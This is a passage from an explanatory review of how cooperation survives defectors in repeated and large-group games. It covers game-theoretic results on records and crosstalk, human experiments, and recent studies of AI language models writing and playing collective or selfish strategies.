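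Involuntary fines can sustain cooperation despite permanent defectors, because they can push a free-rider's payoff below the average without lowering everyone else's as much. Rewards can also work if they come from outside the group. A single rich sponsor could pay every contributor, as long as the players know the sponsor is rational. If every sponsor has a small chance of being someone who never pays, the arrangement breaks down as the population grows.

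Another example makes the condition precise. Players meet in pairs and know who their partner is. Helping costs the helper C, gives the partner B, and gives everyone else in the population X. If X is 0, this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between two people who recognise each other. If X equals B, it makes no difference who the partner is, as in the anonymous game. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that rational players can cooperate if they are patient enough, everyone can see all moves, and

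X < (B − C)/2.

Almost nobody cooperates in a large population if X is above a threshold, which is X = 1 when help costs 1 and is worth 3 to the partner. Players can refuse to help a defector, but they can't stop the defector from benefiting when other players help one another. When X is large enough, refusing to help a defector lowers the population's average payoff more than it lowers the defector's advantage.

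The result assumes that nobody's type is especially informative about any particular other person's type. For example, if siblings nearly always had the same type, the others could catch a copier by checking how the copier's sibling behaved.

### An older reason for pessimism about large groups

Older anti-folk theorems reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In Edward Green (1980) and Hamid Sabourian (1990), players can't see individual moves and respond only to a noisy signal about the whole population. One player's move hardly affects the outcome, as with collective punishment in large groups, so cheating becomes nearly undetectable.

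Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, generalized this argument using differential privacy, a tool from data privacy. A signal is differentially private if changing one player's move changes the probability of any signal only slightly. For example, players might see a noisy count of defectors. Pai and colleagues show that when signals have this property and the discount factor is fixed, players must act in every round nearly as they would in a one-shot game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means defecting if the gain from defecting is large compared with the effect of the signal.

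These older theorems depend on how patient the players are. For a given signal, more patient players care more about a small change in the chance of future punishment, so cooperation may return. Better monitoring could also restore it. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result assumes an unpredictable number of permanent defectors, but it holds at every level of patience, even when everyone sees every move perfectly. In that case, cooperation requires players to be able to punish a defector individually.

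### Counting each player's defections

Records make individual punishment possible among strangers. Under GrimK, the rule from Clark and colleagues described earlier, two players cooperate only if both are in good standing, with fewer than K marks each. Every defection earns a mark, a cooperative move occasionally earns one by mistake, and marks never disappear. After each round, newcomers with clean records replace a fixed share of players, chosen at random.

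A player's record contains only their own moves, so a player in good standing who defects against a partner in bad standing gets a mark, even though the rule requires that defection. The more players are in bad standing, the faster everyone else's records get worse.

A little tolerance makes a great difference in a population that turns over quickly. Clark and colleagues give an example in which players stay for five rounds on average and 2 per cent of cooperative moves earn a mark by mistake. If K = 1, only 25 per cent of players are in good standing once the population settles down. If K = 2, that share can settle at 99 per cent, provided that most players start with good records.

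But players must also want to follow the rule. Take a game with g = 1/2 and l = 5/2, and suppose that players stay for 100 rounds on average and that 1 per cent of cooperative moves earn a mark by mistake. The formulas in Clark and colleagues give these results:

| K | Players in good standing | Do players gain by breaking the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | yes |
| 10 | 11% | yes |
| 20 | 23% | yes |
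| 30 | 38% | yes |
| 35 | 50% | yes |
| 36 | 53% | no |
| 37 | 58% | no |
| 38 or more | nearly 100% | yes |

When K is 35 or less, too few players are in good standing for a good record to be worth protecting, so a player with a clean record does better by cheating a cooperative partner. When K is 38 or more, nearly everybody stays in good standing for life, and a player with a clean record can defect dozens of times without consequence. Only 36 and 37 work. (At many values of K, the population could also settle at a higher share than the table shows, but players would keep to the rule only at one of these, 71 per cent at K = 37.)

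### The payoffs that make records work

The limits on K come from the value of a mark. Suppose players stay for a long time and recording errors are very rare, and let μ be the share of players in good standing. A player in good standing gets marks mainly by meeting partners in bad standing, which happens in a share 1 − μ of rounds. Room for one more mark therefore lasts 1/(1 − μ) rounds on average, including μ/(1 − μ) rounds of mutual cooperation, each worth 1.

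Suppose a player who is one mark away from losing good standing meets a partner in bad standing. The rule tells the player to defect, but the player could avoid the mark by cooperating, which lowers the player's payoff by l. The player will obey the rule only if l is greater than μ/(1 − μ), so μ must be less than l/(1 + l).

A player with a clean record who cheats a partner in good standing gains g but uses up room for one mark. The player will miss that room only after staying in the population long enough to run out of marks, which happens with probability 1 − μ. The expected loss from cheating is therefore (1 − μ) × μ/(1 − μ) = μ, so cheating leaves the player worse off if μ is greater than g.

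The share of players in good standing must therefore satisfy

g < μ < l/(1 + l).

If g is less than l/(1 + l), Clark and colleagues prove that a suitable K brings the share of players in good standing as close to l/(1 + l) as desired, as lifetimes become long and errors rare. If g is greater than l/(1 + l), no K sustains any cooperation in that limit. With g = 1/2 and l = 5/2, the largest possible share is 71 per cent. Partners cooperate only when both are in good standing, so they cooperate in about 51 per cent of meetings.

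The condition requires l to be greater than g, meaning that a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. Economists call this strategic complementarity. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals that mob a predator, which is dangerous for each of them but much less so if the others join in. Axelrod's payoffs have the opposite property, since g is 1 and l is 1/2. The linear public goods game is on the borderline, because contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1 − r/n whatever the others do. With two players, g therefore equals l, so records of a player's own moves can't support cooperation.

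Clark and colleagues don't include permanent defectors in their model, but we can use the same formulas to work out how one would do. In the example with K = 37, a lone permanent defector exploits partners for 37 rounds and then earns nothing, averaging about 0.27 a round over its life, compared with 0.34 for the others. Once a permanent defector has lost good standing, players in good standing must defect against it under the rule, and they get a mark each time they do. If there were many permanent defectors, the others would therefore collect marks faster, and the population would need a higher K to keep the same share of players in good standing.

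### What a record should contain

GrimK wastes many marks on players who defected only because the rule required it. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, compared records that show only a player's own moves with records that also show what each partner did to that player. With the second kind, others can tell a justified defection from an unjustified one. The paper shows that such records can support full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma when players live long and errors are rare. Players in bad standing can also regain good standing.

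They compare the two kinds to online marketplaces. On eBay, users can see a trader's ratings but not how the trader's past partners behaved. On Airbnb, users can also look up the feedback those partners received.

When records show only a player's own moves, full cooperation is still possible in some games if players use more complicated strategies than GrimK. This requires either strong enough strategic complementarity, or some complementarity and a small enough gain from cheating. Otherwise, nobody cooperates in any of the equilibria that Clark and colleagues consider, in which players strictly prefer to follow the rule and no pair would be better off coordinating on another equilibrium.

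When the gain from cheating is large, cooperation depends on "supercooperators", who at certain points in their record cooperate with anyone, even a partner who is about to defect. They lose by doing so, but they avoid marks on their records, which keeps the number of players in bad standing from growing too large. How much defection a player tolerates depends on that player's own record.

### Judging a stranger by a few past actions

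*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models a population in which each player sees only a small random sample of what the current partner did to others in the past. Most players maximise their own payoff, but a small share are committed to fixed strategies, which may include always defecting.

When players see at least two past actions and l is greater than g, cooperation survives if players cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more, while after seeing exactly one, some defect and the rest cooperate. If too many players defected after seeing one defection, defecting would damage a player's reputation so much that nobody in that situation would want to defect. If too few did, everyone in that situation would want to. The share that defects settles at the level where players are indifferent between defecting and cooperating.

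The rule has limited tolerance for a defection that might have been an exception. The committed players help make it work because their presence makes a defection a sign of how the partner may behave next. Without that information, players would have no reason to respond to a defection.

Cooperation fails if g is greater than l. The gain from defecting is then largest against people who are likely to cooperate, so players have less reason to defect against a partner with several defections in the sample than against one with none. A player who always defects would therefore meet more cooperation than others do. Heller and Mohlin prove that permanent defection is the only stable outcome in such games if players respond only to what they see about the current partner. Without that assumption, Heller and Mohlin can rule out only full cooperation.

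If players see only one past action, cooperation also requires g to be no greater than 1. A sample of one action can't include two defections, so a permanent defector looks the same as somebody who defected once, and some partners will cooperate with the defector.

Seeing more about past meetings can help or hurt cooperation, depending on what players see. If the sample shows both players' moves in each past meeting, cooperation is possible only if g is less than (l + 1)/2. This allows cooperation in some games where g is greater than l, but rules it out in others where l is greater than g. The best arrangement shows only what a player did to partners who cooperated. Cooperation is then possible in every prisoner's dilemma, including Axelrod's, because the sample doesn't show defections against defectors.

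### When one relationship affects another

Even players who recognise their partners may let one relationship influence another. For example, somebody treated badly by one colleague may be less helpful to the next. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, modelled players who play a separate repeated game with each partner but sometimes respond to what a different partner did last. They might confuse the two partners or deliberately pass on the treatment they received.

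One simulation placed 24 Tit for Tat players and one permanent defector on a five-by-five grid. Without crosstalk, only the defector's neighbours would ever defect, and only against the defector. With crosstalk, they sometimes defected against their other neighbours, who retaliated and passed the defection on until nobody cooperated. Tit for Tat with crosstalk is in effect a slow contagion strategy. Reiter and colleagues found that cooperation collapses this way on every network they studied and at any crosstalk rate above zero, though it takes longer when crosstalk is rare.

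Forgiveness can stop the spread. When players forgave a third of defections, only those near the permanent defector earned less. But forgiveness also benefits the defector directly. Reiter and colleagues give a formula for the payoffs. For 16 players who all play with one another, where helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the partner, it gives these limits:

| Chance of responding to a different partner's move | Most forgiveness at which others still earn more than the defector | Forgiveness that gives them the largest advantage |
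|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 0% |
| 10% | 57% | 6% |
| 20% | 51% | 7% |
| 40% | 35% | 7% |
| 60% | 2% | 1% |

Without crosstalk, Tit for Tat is the best defence against a permanent defector. With a little crosstalk, forgiving some defections helps keep them from spreading. Once crosstalk is very common, players can't stop defection from spreading, but forgiving less at least keeps the defector's payoff down.

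Crosstalk also does less harm when players have fewer partners, because the last move a player saw is then more likely to have come from the current partner. Players who forgive a third of defections earn more than the defector at crosstalk rates of up to 41 per cent when all 16 play with one another, and up to 85 per cent when each plays only with two neighbours on a circle.

Reiter and colleagues also let strategies evolve by imitation and random experimentation, with a benefit ten times the cost and a crosstalk rate of 50 per cent. Forgiving strategies became common on the circle and the grid, but not when everybody played with everybody else.

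## How much defection do people tolerate in experiments?

The models so far assign each player a rule for responding to defection. Experiments can show which rules people use. Most experiments measure how a person's cooperation changes with other people's, and few test for a single cut-off.

### Measuring conditional cooperation

The economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced the standard method in 2001. Groups of four play a public goods game once. Each player has 20 tokens, and every token contributed returns 0.4 to each member, so the return factor is 1.6. Players first choose a contribution without knowing what the others will do. They then fill in a table with what they would give for each average contribution the other three might make. The table determines the real contribution of one randomly chosen member, so every entry could cost the player money.

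Just under a third of the 44 participants chose to give nothing, whatever the others gave, as someone who cares only about their own earnings would. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more the others gave. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and found that conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and that free-riding was frequent.

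The table may partly measure confusion. In two later experiments, people filled it in knowing that the other players were computers and that nobody else would benefit from their contributions. About half were still classified as conditional cooperators, and in one of the experiments these participants were more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game.

People's responses also depend on the payoffs. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had 290 people play eight versions of a two-player game in which the second player responds to the first player's move. Depending on the version, between 27 and 48 per cent of participants cooperated only if the first player had, and between 40 and 59 per cent always defected. More than 70 per cent changed their response at least once across the eight games. They were more likely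 to return cooperation when they gained less by defecting and when defecting cost the other player more.

People are more consistent when the payoffs stay the same. Baader and colleagues cite a study that tested the same people three times over five months. Half of them gave the same type of response every time, and 71 per cent of that half were conditional cooperators. So a person's tolerance is partly a stable trait, but an estimate from one game may not hold in a game with different stakes.

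### Why contributions decline

In most repeated public goods experiments, people contribute a good deal at first and less as the game goes on. A mixture of conditional cooperators and free-riders is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose one member of a group of four never contributes, and each of the others gives the average of what their three co-players gave in the previous round. If those three each give 10 tokens in the first round, they each give about 6.7 in the second, 4.4 in the third and 2 in the fifth.

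Contributions can also fall without any free-riders. If all four players give 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions drop from 10 tokens to about 4 by the fifth round and 1.3 by the tenth. In *Heterogeneous Social Preferences And The Dynamics Of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline mainly to this preference for giving a little less than others do.

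In these examples, each defection lowers cooperation without ending it, whereas under a strict rule a single defection would end it. The damage depends more on the share of free-riders than on their number. With one free-rider in a group of ten, the nine matching players would still each give 6.2 tokens in the fifth round.

### Pairs and larger groups

In the doctoral thesis *Models of social behaviour based on game theory*, Grujić (2012) reports an experiment with 228 people in groups of two to five. They played about 100 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In each round, a player chose one move that applied to all co-players. For each co-player who cooperated, a player got 7 points for cooperating or 10 for defecting. Players got nothing from co-players who defected. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any discount factor of at least 0.3, whatever the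 group's size.

People in groups of two to five cooperated at about the same rate in the first round. In pairs, cooperation fell for about twenty rounds and then rose to more than 80 per cent. In the larger groups, it declined and didn't recover. Grujić points out that earlier experiments were too short to show the rise in pairs.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann designed their experiment so that the minimum discount factor was the same for every group size. Group size did not change what a player earned when everyone cooperated, when everyone defected, or when one player did the opposite of all the others. The 142 participants each played 21 games, in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Players could change their move at any moment and saw what share of the group was cooperating. Games lasted a minute on average.

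In the half of the sessions where players could only cooperate or defect, pairs cooperated 57 per cent of the time and groups of nine cooperated 13 per cent of the time. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more from game to game, but larger groups did not. Groups of four or more lost nearly all their cooperation within the first minute of a game.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the difference to strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which strategies other players will choose. Suppose each co-player is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. The chance that all of them use grim trigger is 1/2 in a pair but 1/256 in a group of nine. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases, but it is much riskier in the larger group. By their formula, cooperation is worth trying in a pair if the co-player has even a 0.2 per cent chance of using grim trigger. In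 a group of nine, each co-player's chance has to be about 45 per cent.

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* by changing group size and payoffs together. In their main experiment, 252 people each played 20 games, with a 3/4 chance of another round after each round. Each member got $20 if the whole group cooperated and $11 if the whole group defected. A player benefited from others' cooperation only if every other member cooperated. Cooperating cost either $9 or $1 a round, whatever the others did.

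If all the others are conditional cooperators, a player who cooperates gains $9 in each later round, or $27 over the average of three later rounds. Trying to cooperate is therefore worthwhile if $27 times the chance that all the others are conditional cooperators is at least the cost of cooperating for one round. The table shows how likely each co-player must be to cooperate for this to hold, and what people did in the last five games.

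| Players | Cost of cooperating | Chance needed for each co-player | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 19% |

Going from two to four players at the same cost nearly eliminated cooperation. Lowering the cost to $1 brought it back to about the level in pairs, as the calculation predicts, but only in later rounds. In the first round, people cooperated much more when the cost was low than the calculation predicts.

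When groups of four could chat before a $9 game, almost everyone cooperated in the first round and 81 per cent did in later rounds. Chat made little lasting difference when the chance of another round was 1/2, which makes cooperation only just an equilibrium. So people in the larger groups had been willing to cooperate, but couldn't count on the others to do the same.

### Why groups of 100 can still contribute

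In several public goods experiments, cooperation did not fall in groups far larger than nine. Isaac and colleagues (1994) compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100, and the largest groups contributed at least as much as the smallest. Martínez-Martínez and Normann also cite Diederich and colleagues (2016), who put 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found that larger groups contributed more.

These experiments typically fix the amount that each contributed unit returns to every member, so the return factor grows with the group. Martínez-Martínez and Normann instead fix what each player earns under full cooperation. The next table compares the two designs. For Martínez-Martínez and Normann's design, it uses the version in which a player gains as much by defecting as they lose by cooperating alone. Gains are in units of what a player gives up by cooperating.

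| Group size | Gain from full cooperation, fixed return of 0.3 | Cooperators needed to beat full defection | Gain from full cooperation, fixed payoffs | Cooperators needed to beat full defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 40 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| 100 | 29 | 4 | 1 | 51 |

In a group of 100 with a fixed return, contributors do better than if nobody contributed as long as there are no more than 96 defectors. With fixed payoffs, the limit is 49. When the return is fixed, people don't need to rely on most of the group, and those who care about others' earnings have more reason to contribute as the group grows.

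The results from smaller groups only partly fit this explanation. In experiments, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return on each unit was low, but less when it was high. In the one-shot games in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, which kept the benefit and cost the same, people in groups of eleven cooperated less than people in pairs. Each condition had about 75 people, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

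### How many defections people let pass

People often let a first defection pass. Grujić cites an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) on repeated two-player games. When a player had cooperated in every round and the partner then defected, the player still cooperated in the next round 42 per cent of the time. Tit for Tat and grim trigger would never do this, while Tit for Two Tats always would.

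In Grujić's own experiment, most people responded to others' cooperation only if they had just cooperated themselves, like the conditional cooperators in the model by Grujić and colleagues. Grujić calls this "moody" conditional cooperation. In a statistical analysis, the previous round was enough to predict people's moves, and earlier rounds did not significantly improve the prediction. People differed a lot in how willing they were to cooperate to begin with, but much less in how strongly they responded to others.

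The cost of cooperating also affects how much people forgive. Boczoń and colleagues found that participants were much more likely to keep trying after a failed round when cooperating cost $1 than when it cost $9.

They also tested a game in which a group of four needed only two cooperators for everyone to get the benefits, though each player still earned $9 more by defecting. Two players could therefore free-ride at no loss to the cooperators. Groups reached this outcome in 26 per cent of rounds. When all four had to cooperate, they never succeeded, but pairs in the ordinary game succeeded in 36 per cent of rounds. Boczoń and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the problem of who gets to free-ride, which Taylor compared to Chicken.

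### Programmed partners

Researchers can control how much defection the other players accept by replacing some of them with computer programs. One experiment drew random groups from a fixed population of people and programs. The programs used the contagion strategy, and the people knew how many programs there were. Once people had learned what happened after a defection, they cooperated more in groups of six than in pairs. A single defection can make five co-players start defecting in a group of six, but only one in a pair.

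Group size usually has the opposite effect. People knew that many of their co-players were strict, so they had less reason to doubt that others would cooperate and more reason to fear the consequences of defecting.

Other experiments have paired people with extortionate programs, which never earn less than their partners. In one, people refused to cooperate fully with such programs, even though refusing lowered their own earnings too, and generous programs earned more than extortionate ones. In a longer experiment in which people knew they were playing a program, the extortionate program did better than the generous one. People may tolerate exploitation more readily when there is no person to punish.

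### A month of the same game

When everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation among self-interested players should break down from the last round backward. Laboratory sessions are usually too short to show whether it breaks down completely. In August 2015, 113 people began an online experiment that ran for 20 weekdays, and 94 finished it. Each day, they played 20 ten-round games with randomly chosen, anonymous partners, for payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1.

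Over the first week, people defected earlier and earlier in the last few rounds, but then the change stopped. About 60 per cent of the players cooperated until a late round and then defected first. The other 36 players almost never defected first, although they had earned less than the rest on every day since the second. Over the whole month, people cooperated in more than 84 per cent of moves.

The payoffs show why a minority can be enough. Suppose a share α of players never defect first, and all the others start defecting in round x. A player who waits until round 10 instead gains 2 points for each of the 10 − x extra rounds of cooperation if the partner is one of the persistent cooperators. With any other partner, the player loses 2 points. Waiting is therefore better if

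α > 1/(11 − x).

When α is 0.4, this holds once the others defect from round 8 or earlier, so players have no reason to start defecting much earlier than that. The players who defected first did so in about round 8.2 on average. If α is below 0.1, waiting isn't worthwhile even when everyone else defects from the first round. In the researchers' simulations, the minimum share was also about 10 per cent.

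The persistent cooperators stopped cooperating once their partner defected, but they began the next game by cooperating again, even after hundreds of games in which a partner had defected near the end. Some said they wanted a fair or good result for both players, while others thought cooperation would benefit them in the long run. The population was small enough for players to expect to meet the same people again, and the payoffs were relatively favourable to cooperation. Players also met only in pairs, so a persistent cooperator could stop cooperating with a defector without hurting anyone else.

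### Human rules and theoretical ones

People in groups follow different rules from those that most models favour. In the models of Joshi and of Boyd and Richerson, only a strict rule can keep defectors out, but people cooperate more as more of the others do. Proportional Tit for Tat is closer to this behaviour, except that it ignores the player's own last move. Grujić found moody conditional cooperators, whose response to others also depends on their own last move, in groups of every size tested. These included groups of five, for which the model by Grujić and colleagues produced no lasting mixture of such players with permanent cooperators and defectors. However, few participants in the experiment always defected, and even fewer always cooperated.

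People in groups also seldom recover the way the all-or-none strategy does, by cooperating again after everyone has defected. In Grujić's experiment, people in pairs cooperated fairly often after their partner had defected, but people in larger groups rarely did after everyone else had defected. This may help explain why only pairs recovered from the early decline in cooperation.

Being able to cooperate partially did not help either, although in Takezawa and Price's model graded reciprocity can spread more easily than all-or-nothing reciprocity. In the other half of Martínez-Martínez and Normann's sessions, players could choose any level of cooperation from none to full. They could have started low and raised it step by step, but too few were willing to go first. Cooperation was much lower than in the all-or-nothing version, even in pairs.

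Having fixed neighbours protects cooperators in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations but has made little difference to how much people cooperate in experiments. In an experiment with 1,229 participants, people cooperated at the same rate on a lattice as on a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, and at a similar rate to people in unstructured populations. Players in those simulations copy neighbours who earn more, whereas the participants mostly responded to how much their neighbours cooperated. Grujić's simulations suggest that it hardly matters whether neighbours stay the same for players who respond this way.

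## How do groups of AI language models cope with defectors?

Researchers have also had AI language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to instructions, play these games. In some experiments they ask the model for each move, and in others they ask it once for a complete strategy, which makes its tolerance easier to measure.

### An early figure for tolerance

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had three models play a two-player prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds against a program that defected at random with a fixed probability. They repeated each game 100 times. Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving and seldom retaliated when the program defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3, Meta's next model, was uncooperative unless the program always cooperated.

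The 30 per cent is a rate of defection over time by a single partner, so it can't be converted to a tolerance t. The program's moves also didn't depend on what the models did, so forgiving it could not win back its cooperation, and each cooperative move only lowered the model's score. All three models are long out of date, and Llama 3 already behaved differently from Llama 2, so the figure is best treated as a historical result.

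### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups. They had in mind AI assistants that act for different users and share a resource but cannot talk to one another. They mention programs that collected training data from small code-hosting sites so aggressively that some of the sites went down.

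Each model received the rules of a game and a prompt to design either a "collective" or a "selfish" strategy, first in words. The prompts used four synonyms for each type, such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic". The same model then turned its description into computer code, which played without further help from the model. This let hundreds of strategies play together with little computation, and a person could read a strategy before using it.

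The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are small, inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for each of three games, for a total of 9,216. Games lasted 20 rounds, and the players knew this. After each round they learned how many others had cooperated but not which ones.

One of the games was the linear public goods game with a return factor of 2. In a group of four, three contributors do better than if nobody contributed, but two only break even, so the highest useful tolerance is one defector.

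### How tolerant the strategies are

To compare strategies, Willis and colleagues computed a "fingerprint" for each one, recording how often it cooperated after each possible history of play. In a group of four, between zero and three of the other players can contribute in any round, so a seven-round game has 5,461 possible histories. They then reduced the fingerprints to two dimensions, which captured about 70 per cent of the differences between strategies, and checked which simple rules lay nearest to each strategy.

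Gemini's collective strategies were nearest to a rule that cooperates only if all three others did, a tolerance of 0. Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule that needs just one other cooperator, a tolerance of 2. The share of histories after which a strategy contributes gives a similar but less extreme picture:

| Strategy | Contributes after |
|---|---|
| Selfish strategies from Claude | 8% of histories |
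| Selfish strategies from GPT | 9% |
| Selfish strategies from Gemini | 14% |
| Fixed rule with t = 0 | 25% |
| Collective strategies from Gemini | 39% |
| Fixed rule with t = 1 | 50% |
| Collective strategies from GPT | 67% |
| Collective strategies from Claude | 68% |
| Fixed rule with t = 2 | 75% |

By this measure, Gemini's collective strategies have a tolerance between 0 and 1. The strategy closest to their average contributes if at least two of the three others did. Otherwise it defects, and in each later round it has a 50 per cent chance of trying cooperation again. That amounts to a tolerance of 1 with some random forgiveness, which suits the payoffs well.

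The typical GPT strategy contributes if at least half the group, including itself, contributed in the previous round. In a group of four, it therefore keeps contributing despite two defectors, but after defecting it contributes again only if at least two others did. The typical Claude strategy always contributes if at least half of the other members did. In a group of four, it contributes 70 per cent of the time if only one other member did, and 25 per cent of the time if none did. Both strategies tolerate one more defector than a group can have while still benefiting its contributors.

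### How welfare falls as the selfish share grows

Willis and colleagues next formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from a single model's strategies. They covered every possible mixture of collective and selfish strategies and drew 200 random groups for each mixture. They scored each group by its welfare efficiency, which is 0 per cent at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 per cent at the highest. In this public goods game, each contribution adds one unit to the group's total, so welfare efficiency is the share of moves that are contributions.

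Claude's and GPT's groups did well when most strategies were collective, but their welfare collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40 per cent. GPT's groups with a selfish majority scored close to the lowest possible. Gemini's groups scored well even when every strategy was selfish.

The two GPT strategies nearest the averages of their sets show how such a collapse can happen. The selfish one defects at first, starts contributing once at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds without a decline, and defects again in the last round. In a group of 64 with 32 players of each kind, the collective players keep contributing because half the group has contributed. The selfish players join them in the third round, and 92 per cent of all moves are contributions. With 31 collective players, first-round contributors are one short of half the group, so everybody defects from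 the second round on, and 2 per cent of all moves are contributions.

Unlike permanent defectors, these selfish players can be led to cooperate, but only if the group starts with enough collective players. For this pair of strategies, the tipping point is half the group. GPT's full set of strategies varies more, and cooperation collapsed on average at a somewhat lower share.

Willis and colleagues think Gemini's groups held up mainly because its selfish strategies were much more likely to contribute in the first round. Its collective strategies cooperated less than those of the other models, so they don't explain the groups' robustness. How well a group copes with selfish members can depend more on how selfish those members are than on how much the others tolerate.

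In a second game, everyone received 2 units if at least half the group contributed, and each defector kept 1 unit. Half the group could therefore defect without anyone losing the 2 units. Claude's groups reached high welfare when about 40 per cent of strategies were collective, GPT's at 45 per cent and Gemini's at 50 per cent. Above those levels, welfare fell because the collective strategies kept contributing even when the group had enough contributors. When most strategies were selfish, larger groups did worse.

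In the third game, players drew on a shared resource, such as a forest, that regrows after each round. A defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. The stock recovers fully each round if everyone cooperates, but it is permanently lost if everyone defects in the first round. Under the game's growth formula, the stock can last only if more than two-thirds of the players cooperate. In a group of four with one constant defector, it settles at 44 per cent of its full size. With two, it shrinks by at least a quarter every round.

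Gemini's groups of four managed the resource well with any mix of collective and selfish strategies, but its groups of 64 reached only 50 per cent efficiency even when every strategy was collective. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size when the group had no selfish strategies, but groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew.

### What spreads when users copy success

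People can change which assistant they use, so Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copy one another. Each user starts with one of the three models and one of the two kinds of instruction. In each generation, a user's assistant plays four games in random groups and the user compares results with one other user. If both earned the same, the user copies the other's model and instruction half the time. If the other earned the most possible and the user the least, the chance is 73 per cent. Users occasionally change model or instruction at random. After 2,000 generations the populations had settled as follows:

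| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Users with the collective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 91% | 56% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 15% | 19% |

Small groups vary more in composition, so some contain only collective strategies and do well, which helps the collective instruction survive. Group size also matters in the public goods game because the return factor stays at 2, so a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. The runs don't show what would happen in a large group where contributors got back as much of each unit as in a small one.

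The 23 per cent score for the collective-risk game is a weaker result than it looks. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24 per cent, because the lowest possible score goes to a group that falls one contributor short of the threshold. In a group of four, universal defection scores 14 per cent, so those groups were reaching their threshold fairly often. In a one-round game with random groups, by contrast, selection would leave only defectors. Contributing would raise a player's expected payoff only if the chance that their contribution decided whether the group reached the threshold were above one half. With this threshold, that chance can't exceed 44 per cent in a group of four or about 10 per cent in a group of 64.

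GPT's selfish strategies did best in large groups, reaching 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, Gemini took over 84 per cent of the population, with its collective and selfish strategies about equally common. Gemini's selfish strategies kept small groups productive, so welfare there could be high without everybody having a collective instruction.

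Efficiency also depends on how strongly users respond to payoffs. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive, efficiency in the public goods game fell from 65 to 49 per cent in groups of four and from 4 to 1 per cent in groups of 64. When they made users a quarter as sensitive, it rose to 71 per cent in groups of four and 19 per cent in groups of 64. Large groups did worse than small ones in every case, in all three games.

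### Societies with persistent cooperators

Models that choose each move separately can adapt to partners in ways that their written strategies might not. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, created societies of five players, all run by the same model. Every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, then played again, without knowing who their partners were. The researchers told none, two or all five of the players to be "resilient cooperators", who treat an occasional defection as a mistake, punish a partner briefly and then return to cooperation, even near the end of the game. The idea comes from the month-long experiment with people, in which a minority almost never defected first.

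The study used five small open models. Three were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and the other two were trained only to follow instructions. Jung and colleagues separately tested models against programs that play extortionate or generous strategies, measuring how much less likely a model was to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

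| Model | Drop in cooperation after being exploited (percentage points) | Change in the ordinary players' cooperation when two of five are persistent cooperators | Change in the persistent cooperators' own cooperation when the other three are ordinary players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 93 | +14 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (reasoning) | 47 | +12 | −19 |
| Olmo-3-7B (reasoning) | 9 | +1 | −12 |
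| Gemma-3-12B | 14 | −9 | −24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −28 | −12 | −6 |

Two persistent cooperators made the other players more cooperative in Qwen and DeepSeek, the two models that reacted most strongly to exploitation, but less cooperative in Gemma and Llama. Llama cooperated more often after being exploited, so its partners had little to lose by defecting. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with cooperation spreading only among players who also respond to defection.

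In every model, the persistent cooperators cooperated less in a mixed society than in one with only their own kind. Their instructions were to answer a defection with a brief one of their own, so they defected more when there was more defection around them.

Players who saw a stranger's public record could respond to that individual's past behavior. In single-round games, the reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with strangers who had mostly cooperated than with those who had mostly defected. For the other models, the difference was 37 points.

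### Three-player groups and networks

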